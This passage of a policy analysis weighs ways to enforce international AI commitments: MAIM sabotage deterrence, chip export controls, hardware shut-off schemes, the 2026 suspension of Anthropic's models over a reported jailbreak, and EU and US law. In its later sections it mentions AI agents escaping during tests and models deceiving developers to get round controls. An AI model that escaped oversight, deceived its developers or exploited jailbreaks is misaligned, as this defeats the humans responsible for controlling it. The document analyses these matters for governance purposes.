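David Abecassis made one of the first published objections to the recursion trigger in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of superintelligence. He thinks the trigger comes too late, since a state that waits for fully automated research has almost no margin for error. A rival could also approach that point gradually, with AI doing slightly more of the research each month, so that no single month's change seems to justify an attack.

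Drawing the line earlier causes other difficulties. A model that programs better is usually more useful for AI research, so an earlier line could catch ordinary commercial products. Developers can't reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and they can make it considerably more capable after its main training. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the early stages of AI improving itself are arguably visible already, because AI engineering now depends so much on coding agents. If so, states have been moving towards the line without agreeing where it is.

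Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems to want to test how destructive it would have to be. Similarly, Delaney notes that Russia can't be sure what would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft.

But a blackout or a foreign jet is obviously unwelcome to the country that suffers it, while companies automate research in their own buildings for commercial reasons, so their government might not know that it had alarmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early, limited sabotage could make the alarm clear. That would work only if the target knew who had attacked it and why, yet Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution. An anonymous attack can delay a project, but the government wouldn't learn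 from it what to stop doing. Since the break-ins of 2026, a government might also suspect that a runaway AI agent had caused the damage.

### Seeing a project approach the line

Even a clear line is useless if a rival can cross it unnoticed. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), points out that chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch but may not reveal how advanced a project is. New algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published his and Khoja's reply to the critics.)

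Arnold worries that American intelligence might miss a breakthrough in China, or might mistake a stockpile of chips for a bid for superintelligence when China was only preparing a national cloud service. AI development is also spread over many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. Spying on them could raise tensions, because a state that learns enough to monitor a rival's progress may also learn enough to copy it.

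False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of the projects a state watches are about to cross the line, and that its intelligence agencies raise the alarm over 90 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the rest. Then only 0.018/0.116, or about 16 per cent, of the alarms would be real.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could threaten something else, such as unrelated industries, but its rival would have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

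Hendrycks and Khoja partly avoid this circularity by starting with ordinary espionage. They also cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to confirm an initial suspicion. Abecassis notes that others consider a much faster recursion plausible, and nobody can observe in advance how fast it would be.

### Stopping a project in time

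Frontier AI projects are currently vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point to huge data centres that are difficult to put underground, lax security at most laboratories and fragile supply chains for advanced chips. They say fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a racing developer would rather spend on research.

Abecassis thinks sabotage would probably delay an AI project rather than make it fail, since developers can notice interference and return to an earlier version of a model. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malware that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, but he writes that it probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games he describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued, but more slowly. He had not seen even physical strikes halt development in a game, though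 he admits the sample is small. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

A delay matters less to a state that expects to win eventually, especially if its rival is delayed just as much, but it could help anyone who needs time to negotiate or investigate.

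AI projects may not stay vulnerable to sabotage, and deliberately keeping them vulnerable would be a strange policy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that the main projects would need security strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing models, yet weak enough for rival governments to see their progress and sabotage them. No company can easily aim for that middle level. Anthropic and others have good reasons to want better protection for their model weights, and that protection may also keep out foreign intelligence services.

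The gap that MAIM tries to fill shows up clearly in a formal model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In its nuclear comparison, a first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize V. If it fails, the attacker suffers a disaster D, and the attempt costs I in either case. The strike breaks even when

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

If π is 0.1, I is 10 and D is 100, the prize must be worth 1,000 to justify the strike, and a worse disaster raises that figure. In the model's AI race, where players choose whether to deploy a powerful system first, the prize needed to justify deployment doesn't depend on D, because waiting doesn't prevent a rival from causing the disaster. The model doesn't include sabotage. If states could reliably stop each other's projects, waiting would be safer and fear of disaster would restrain them more, but it would restrain them much less if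 they could only delay each other.

### Willingness to attack

The United States and China would each be threatening a nuclear-armed state. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they don't rule out such a war. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

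Hendrycks and Khoja think attitudes will change as officials come to understand the danger. Nuclear deterrence, they argue, would also have seemed absurd in 1930. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme by force, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Outsiders could also lose access to an AI project after an attack, as they did in Iran after the attacks of 2025.

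Delaney roughly estimates the probabilities for a case where the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The product is about 25 per cent, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But on his own definitions, the first two steps are enough for that delay, so its chance is 42 per cent, and 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also backs down. All three inputs are one analyst's judgment, but they illustrate that a threat can slow a project without making a government abandon it.

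### Would restraint be rewarded?

A state that complies needs to know that its rivals will not sabotage its projects. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend ways to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve consumers. But if false alarms were common, a compliant state would still run a substantial risk of attack (the probability f in the earlier condition).

It would also need to know that its rivals were holding back. MAIM is one of three parts of *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Mazarr describes the others as preventing the uncontrolled spread of advanced chips and other AI capabilities, and making sure other countries don't reach superintelligence first. To Beijing, this could mean accepting limits on Chinese projects while the United States kept its lead and continued to restrict chips.

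Delaney doubts that any promise the United States made beforehand would bind it once it had overwhelming power. He raises the possibility of building a rule into its AI models against helping to overthrow foreign governments, but he expects Washington to be reluctant to restrict itself so tightly. He is more hopeful about a mutual slowdown, because if China were frightened enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own projects in return.

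Mazarr instead wants the United States and China to pledge formally not to attack each other's AI progress, and to support the pledge with transparency. The pledge could still leave room for some enforcement if it protected only projects that stayed within certain limits, but the two countries would first have to agree on those limits.

### Why the threat could cause a war

Suppose a government puts its loss if a rival won at 100, and its expected loss from retaliation for a successful cyberattack at 10. It gains from attacking if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the rival is about to win, so the alarm in the earlier example, with its 16 per cent chance of being right, would be enough. A missile strike that led to a loss of 60 would not be worthwhile on the same evidence. But if the government feared for its survival and put its loss from the rival winning at 1,000,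 even the missile strike would seem worthwhile if the chance of that win were above 6 per cent.

Threats of weaker responses are therefore credible, but governments could easily use those responses by mistake. Threats of stronger responses become credible mainly when a government is frightened enough to act on poor evidence. Arnold describes how fear on one side can increase fear on the other. If each government expects to be attacked once it looks close to success, each has a reason to attack first. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

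Hiding and protecting data centres makes this worse, because the weaker responses stop working as the centres become harder to sabotage quietly. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) regard deterrence as promising overall but concede that the regime would then depend on the threat of missile attacks and become dangerously unstable. A government that saw a rival moving its computers underground would also have reason to act before the work was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

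They argue that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could indeed push states towards war without it, and talks about red lines would probably make a mistake less likely. But an announced policy of sabotage also gives a rival a new reason to hide its work. Whether MAIM calms the race depends largely on whether talks and inspections begin before the threats, which are much quicker to arrange.

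### Does any state have this policy?

Before the break-ins of summer 2026, Mazarr wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to think in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not appear "bent on racing to superintelligence".

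Governments could be secretly preparing to sabotage rivals' AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies and military cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and plan ways to disrupt it. Secret preparations might stop a project, but they can't deter a rival who doesn't suspect them.

Some of MAIM's critics at RAND would rather protect countries from AI than have them threaten each other's projects. Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, would combine the pledge against attacks with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and protection for the rest of society. It would also hide, disperse and harden parts of the AI industry, removing the vulnerability that MAIM depends on. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many steps, so no single moment would give one country total power or make an attack worthwhile. Frelinger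 and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly recommend resilience whatever course AI takes, and say that their strategy isn't meant to restrict the pace of progress.

These plans would reduce the temptation to attack, which is an advantage if Mazarr is right about gradual progress, but they would do little to stop a reckless project. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a series of games to study the race and finds that accumulating shared risks, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals, could create conditions for cooperation. That would give states a reason to negotiate limits in addition to preparing for the consequences of having none.

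### An agreed rule or a demand?

MAIM, as its authors have presented it, begins with a demand. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which sets out their case, urges the United States to make clear that any destabilising rival project "will provoke retaliation". Rehman and colleagues call such threats unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. Even if they are right, the target has not promised to comply, and it may see the threat as an attempt to preserve the threatening country's lead.

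Hendrycks and Khoja want the standoff to develop into enforceable agreements. They argue that wary rivals won't accept a halt unless somebody can detect violations and stop them. An agreement could supply much of what the threat lacks, including a line both sides accept, inspectors to check that neither crosses it, and a promise not to attack projects that stay within it. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Those are easier to monitor, but restricting them would delay some of AI's benefits.

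Sabotage would also have an advantage under an agreement that it lacks in a race, because a few months' delay could give inspectors time to investigate and other members time to respond. In a race, that delay won't make a government give up a project it thinks will give it global dominance. A prior finding of breach would make it easier for third countries to support the response, as in Thompson's account of sanctions. The finding wouldn't make every response lawful, since the countermeasures that international law allows an injured state don't include armed force.

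Between the United States and China, then, probably only the threat of milder forms of sabotage could back up an agreed commitment, and only while their data centres remained vulnerable. Bombing a data centre in either country would risk nuclear war, even if that country had broken a treaty. Without an agreement, the threat amounts to a demand that a rival stop its project. The rival can comply or, if it doubts that it would be safe after stopping, hide the project.

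## Can a violator be denied chips, computing power and models?

Denying a violator advanced chips could slow a dangerous AI project much as sabotage would, but without attacking anyone's territory. It is the most discussed material penalty for breaking an AI commitment because frontier developers need enormous numbers of these chips and only a few companies can make them.

Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train its Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and developers have since built much larger clusters. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips. TSMC makes them, including the H200, in Taiwan, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. If the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands agreed to cut off a country's chips, few countries could replace them within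 a decade, with China the most likely exception.

### American export controls and their reversals

The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), released the first broad restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It tightened them a year later. BIS said it aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture those critical for military advantage, and nobody claimed that China had broken a promise about AI.

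American policy has changed direction several times since. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide and controlled some model weights. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers.

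Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the US conditions for exporting Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Exports could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25 per cent tariff on them. Officials seem to have concluded that controlled sales might slow China's efforts to make its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

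By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but they reportedly did not go ahead after guidance from the Chinese government, which was promoting domestic chips and worried that the American ones had hidden vulnerabilities (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

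Chinese companies could also rent computing power. They could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they appeared free to use them in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. BIS introduced its remote-access rule in November 2026 to stop this, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

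Anyone supplying advanced American chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Meta reports that its largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, or nearly five years on 750 H100s. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to run a modest service, but not enough at one site for a frontier training run.

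Smuggling is harder to measure. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. This wide range suggests that the US government has only a vague idea of how often its controls fail.

China's own production is growing, though from a low base. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. The 910C is weaker than Nvidia's best chips, so chip counts alone overstate Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's.

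China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, minerals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. Within weeks it agreed to suspend them for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington enforced the new rule on remote access. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* expect Beijing to answer further restrictions in kind. The sanctioners' dilemma is especially severe here because the United States loses Nvidia's sales under a chip embargo and may lose its supply of minerals too.

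### Controls that punish no breach

The United States would have restricted China's access to chips even if China had kept every AI commitment. However much the restrictions hurt, they give China no reason to keep a commitment unless it is assured that doing so would let it avoid them.

To enforce a commitment, chip controls would have to tighten after a breach and loosen in response to compliance. Loosening them may be the more powerful of the two. Suppose unrestricted access to American chips would be worth 100 to a country, and existing controls already deny it 80 of that. Threatening to take away the remaining 20 cannot deter a breach worth 30, even if detection is certain. But if the United States restored full access in return for compliance, a violator would risk losing the whole 100, and a 50 per cent chance of detection and punishment would be enough to deter the same breach.

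The obvious objection is that a country could stockpile the restored chips for two years, then break its promise with a much larger cluster than it would otherwise have had. This is a serious problem, and supplying older chips in small batches reduces it but doesn't solve it. Controls that don't punish a breach at least limit how fast a country could cheat.

The promise to loosen restrictions also has to be credible. After American policy changed course in May 2025, December 2025 and November 2026, a Chinese official has little reason to trust a licence that could be withdrawn under the next president, or even next month. CNA reports that Trump has suggested the United States might sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That would tie access to the chips' age rather than to China's conduct.

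The November rule makes supply depend partly on a country's conduct. It requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and officials will consider how well each country enforces export controls and coordinates with BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions, among other measures, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia therefore has a reason to police its data centres. The same arrangement could in principle reward countries for keeping AI safety commitments, but for now it rewards them for helping to restrict China.

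The rule is also a poor example of how to provide assurance. BIS now maintains that renting this computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. A data centre that followed the earlier advice could now look like a violator.

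### Making supply depend on conduct

Under the simplest conditional scheme, the supplier would deliver chips in instalments and stop after a breach. Each licence would expire unless the supplier's government renewed it, so punishing a breach would require no new decision. A buyer might accept the supplier's control over deliveries because the alternative is fewer chips or none.

Cutting off chip supplies would take effect slowly, because chips already delivered keep working. Suppose a country has a million chips and expects another 125,000 every quarter. If deliveries stop, it will have 11 per cent fewer chips after three months than it would have had, and 33 per cent fewer after a year. A developer that already has enough chips for its next training run might not notice until the run was over.

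Several researchers therefore want to build shut-off mechanisms into the chips themselves. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) collect such mechanisms into what they call a Compute Pause Button. One is offline licensing, under which a chip would need a digitally signed licence for a certain amount of computation and would stop working once it had used that up. The chip would check the signature itself, so the owner could not avoid the limit by disconnecting it from the internet. After a breach, the issuer would stop renewing the licences, and the violator would lose the use of chips it already had.

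Limits built into chips would lower the gain from attempting a breach. They are not really penalties, because they would apply before any breach occurred. A cap would stop a training run from exceeding an agreed amount of computation, and a "fixed set" mechanism would prevent owners from linking chips into larger clusters. The thresholds that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention include 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. A cluster of that size could reach the training threshold in about 28 hours at full speed. The limits would need regular revision, because better algorithms would steadily make the same number of operations more dangerous.

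The hardest question is who issues the licences. If an American company or agency did, Washington could switch off China's AI industry, perhaps during a quarrel over Taiwan. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in an earlier chip, which Nvidia denied. A small country that can't get good chips any other way might take the risk. As an inducement, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues propose in a RAND working paper (2024) that chips with such mechanisms be exempt from export controls that would otherwise block their sale. But a country that can make its own adequate chips has much less reason to agree.

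Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are meant to give rival states joint control over limits on AI chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe an extra processor, sealed in with the AI chip, that could prove what the chip had done and restrict what it could do. States could agree on the rules these processors apply and update them together. Updates might require the approval of all the main parties or a large majority, with a baseline set of rules to fall back on. No single government could then impose new limits on the others.

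Each side would still have to trust the hardware. If the United States and China could not agree on one design, each could supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. This would roughly double the overhead, for example from 5 to 10 per cent of the cost. Both processors would need a protective enclosure that neither side could open undetected. Aarne and Petrie regard physical protection as a less established science than software security.

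Mass production offers other chances to cheat. If inspectors took apart one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10 per cent chance if there were 100. This inspection rate may be enough to prevent a secret frontier training run, which needs thousands of chips, but not to protect a model's weights, since a thief might need only one compromised device to extract them.

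| Proposal | Effect of a breach | Who holds the switch | Why a state might accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in instalments | Future deliveries stop | The supplier's government | It gets chips it could not otherwise buy |
| Offline licensing | Installed chips stop when their licences run out | Whoever signs the licences | Exemption from export controls |
| Caps and fixed sets | The chip blocks some breaches outright | Whoever sets the limit | Rivals' chips have the same limit |
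| FlexHEGs | The chip applies rules the parties have agreed | The parties jointly | No rival can change the rules alone |

The large number of chips already in use without any such mechanism weakens all the hardware schemes in practice. States would have to register those chips or wait for them to become obsolete. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, particularly those that modify hardware, are not ready to deploy. For the next few years, a government that wants to punish a breach by denying compute would mostly have to stop chip deliveries.

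### The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

Access to a model can disappear much faster than a supply of chips. On 12 June 2026, days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required a licence for any export or transfer of the models, including to any foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for everybody because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

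The two sides described the danger differently. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details. The company understood the government's concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. It said it had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Both accounts may be accurate, since a jailbreak would make diversion more worrying. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Kessler later told Congress that the controls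 had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global (2026)).

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing an evaluation of the risks that the models "now presented", and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained new filters to block the reported technique, and a federal testing centre had stress-tested them, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic also made four commitments to the government, listed by GovConWire, including giving officials more access to evaluate models before release.

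The suspension is a good example of leverage over a company. It took effect within hours, deprived Anthropic of something it badly wanted back, and ended once the company had changed its safeguards. That is closer to tightening and loosening restrictions in response to conduct than anything the US government has done with chips, although Anthropic had not broken a commitment.

It is a much worse example of leverage over a foreign state. Washington made no demand of any foreign government, and customers in Britain, Japan and the United States lost access along with anyone in Moscow. A usable penalty would cut off one country and leave the rest alone, which would require developers to know who their customers are. Even then it would do little to China, because Anthropic already refused to serve the country and Chinese-controlled companies. Allies depend more on American models, but an ally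 that has seen access end overnight has a reason to keep an alternative ready.

The November chip rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The US government can still send individual companies letters like the one Anthropic received. But it has no standing rule that specifies which conduct would make a foreign government lose access, or how that government could regain it.

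### How long would denial matter?

A country that loses access to the best American models can use open-weight ones, whose weights anyone may download. No government can switch off a copy already running on someone else's computers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged the best models by about three months on average. A year earlier, using different methods, it had put the lag at about a year.

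If the lag is three months, denial delays the target's access to any particular capability by only about three months, but it keeps the target three months behind for as long as the denial lasts. That is a nuisance for a bank, but it might matter a great deal to an army or a company racing to automate AI research. The lag also varies between tasks, and the averages predate the models of 2026. The lag could grow if open-weight developers stopped publishing their best work.

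The effect of denying chips should last longer, but it shrinks as algorithms become more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with half the computing power it needs for a certain model would wait about eight months for better algorithms to make up the difference, and one with a tenth would wait about 27 months. Their uncertainty range of five to 14 months per halving means the second wait could be anywhere from 17 to 47 months. These are waits to reach a fixed level of performance, and a rival with plenty of chips would have moved beyond that level by then.

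Chips also matter after training. A country can download an open-weight model for free, but it needs computing power to run the model, and a great deal to run thousands of copies as agents. Denying chips therefore limits how much a violator can do with a downloaded model, even though nobody can take the model back.

Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so Beijing partly controls access to advanced AI. If the United States cut off a third country for a dangerous breach, that country could turn to models from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Washington and Beijing could deny it far more together than either could alone, but they would first have to agree that a breach had occurred.

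## Can national law penalise the breach of an international pledge?

National law can penalise a single company, whereas export controls mostly hit whole countries, including companies that have done nothing wrong. Governments agree on an international standard, a legislature makes it a legal duty at home, and a regulator or court penalises companies that fall short. Bank capital rules work this way. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, issues standards with no legal force, but a national supervisor can punish a bank for breaking the version in national law.

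National penalties don't work against governments. No regulator can be expected to fine its own state for breaking a promise to another state, and a government that wants to break a promise can often change the law first. If the Pentagon ignored the Trump-Xi understanding on military decisions, no American agency would be responsible for penalising it.

Courts occasionally hold governments to their international commitments. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the European Convention on Human Rights to uphold an order for the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions faster. The EU's Court of Justice can fine member states that ignore its judgments. But neither the United States nor China has accepted an outside court's authority over how it develops AI, and their own courts have no binding treaty on frontier AI to apply.

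### The EU AI Act

The AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Providers of the most capable models, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence among these risks. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, the Act applies only from August 2027, according to the Commission.

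The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the company to correct problems. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can also have a company restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. If, during those talks, the company offers commitments to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make them legally binding.

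The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of $50 billion that year could therefore pay up to $1.5 billion. Using the previous year's turnover helps fast-growing companies such as AI developers. If a company's turnover rose from $20 billion in the previous year to $50 billion in the current one, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

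Even a $1.5 billion fine may be too small to deter a breach. A company with a steady annual turnover of $50 billion takes in $12.5 billion every three months. If skipping an evaluation let it release a model three months early, and the release raised revenue by 10 per cent in that time, it would take in an extra $1.25 billion. Even if half of that were profit, the maximum fine would deter the company only if its chance of paying were above about 42 per cent. Losing the European market is a much heavier penalty. If a fifth of the company's sales were in the EU, a year's exclusion would cost it $10 billion in revenue.

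The Commission can impose the same maximum fine on a company that withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. This makes it risky for a company to leave the Commission unsure whether it has complied, as companies could do with outsiders under the White House commitments.

A fine still takes time, because the Commission must first find that the company acted intentionally or negligently and let it answer the preliminary findings. The Court of Justice may then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

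### A voluntary code with legal consequences

The Act's duties are broad, so independent experts drew up a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that explains in more detail how to meet them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

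The safety chapter puts a commitment very similar to the Seoul promise under a binding law. Developers that sign it must write a safety framework, decide what level of risk is acceptable and hold back if a model exceeds it. Breaking the Code isn't an offence in itself, but it makes it harder for a signatory to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission must also consider a company's Code commitments when it sets a fine. The Act doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower the amount, so a company might get a lower fine for signing or a higher one for breaking its commitments.

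Unlike the Seoul text, the Code doesn't always require publication. Companies give the framework to the AI Office and publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral, which had no published framework in June 2026, could therefore be breaking its Seoul promise while complying with the Code.

### What the Commission has done so far

By early December 2026, the Commission had used its new powers over these models only to ask questions. It had not fined any provider or ordered one to withdraw a model.

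Accounts differ on when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, and Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) gives 1 September. Mätzler is probably best placed to know, since he is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Some requests asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office.

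The Commission then turned to the summer's break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the Act's scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

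Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Detection is still a weak point. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A legal duty to report incidents can't do much about those the company itself has missed. The AI Office also has limited staff to look for them. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of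 the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. But it requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

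The Commission's case looks strongest where a company was testing a model it already sold in Europe. For an unreleased model, the wording of the exemption gives the company a serious defence. It would be unfortunate if the law did not cover unreleased models, because a developer's most dangerous model may well be one of them.

### American state and federal law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies more on companies' own rules. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, describe how it incorporates international standards, and then follow it. The state's attorney general enforces the law, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion takes in about ten minutes.

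The law makes a company's own promise enforceable, but the company can still write a weak one. The law's reporting rule is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, though a separate category covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls. A break-in that only exposed data might therefore not qualify.

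New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

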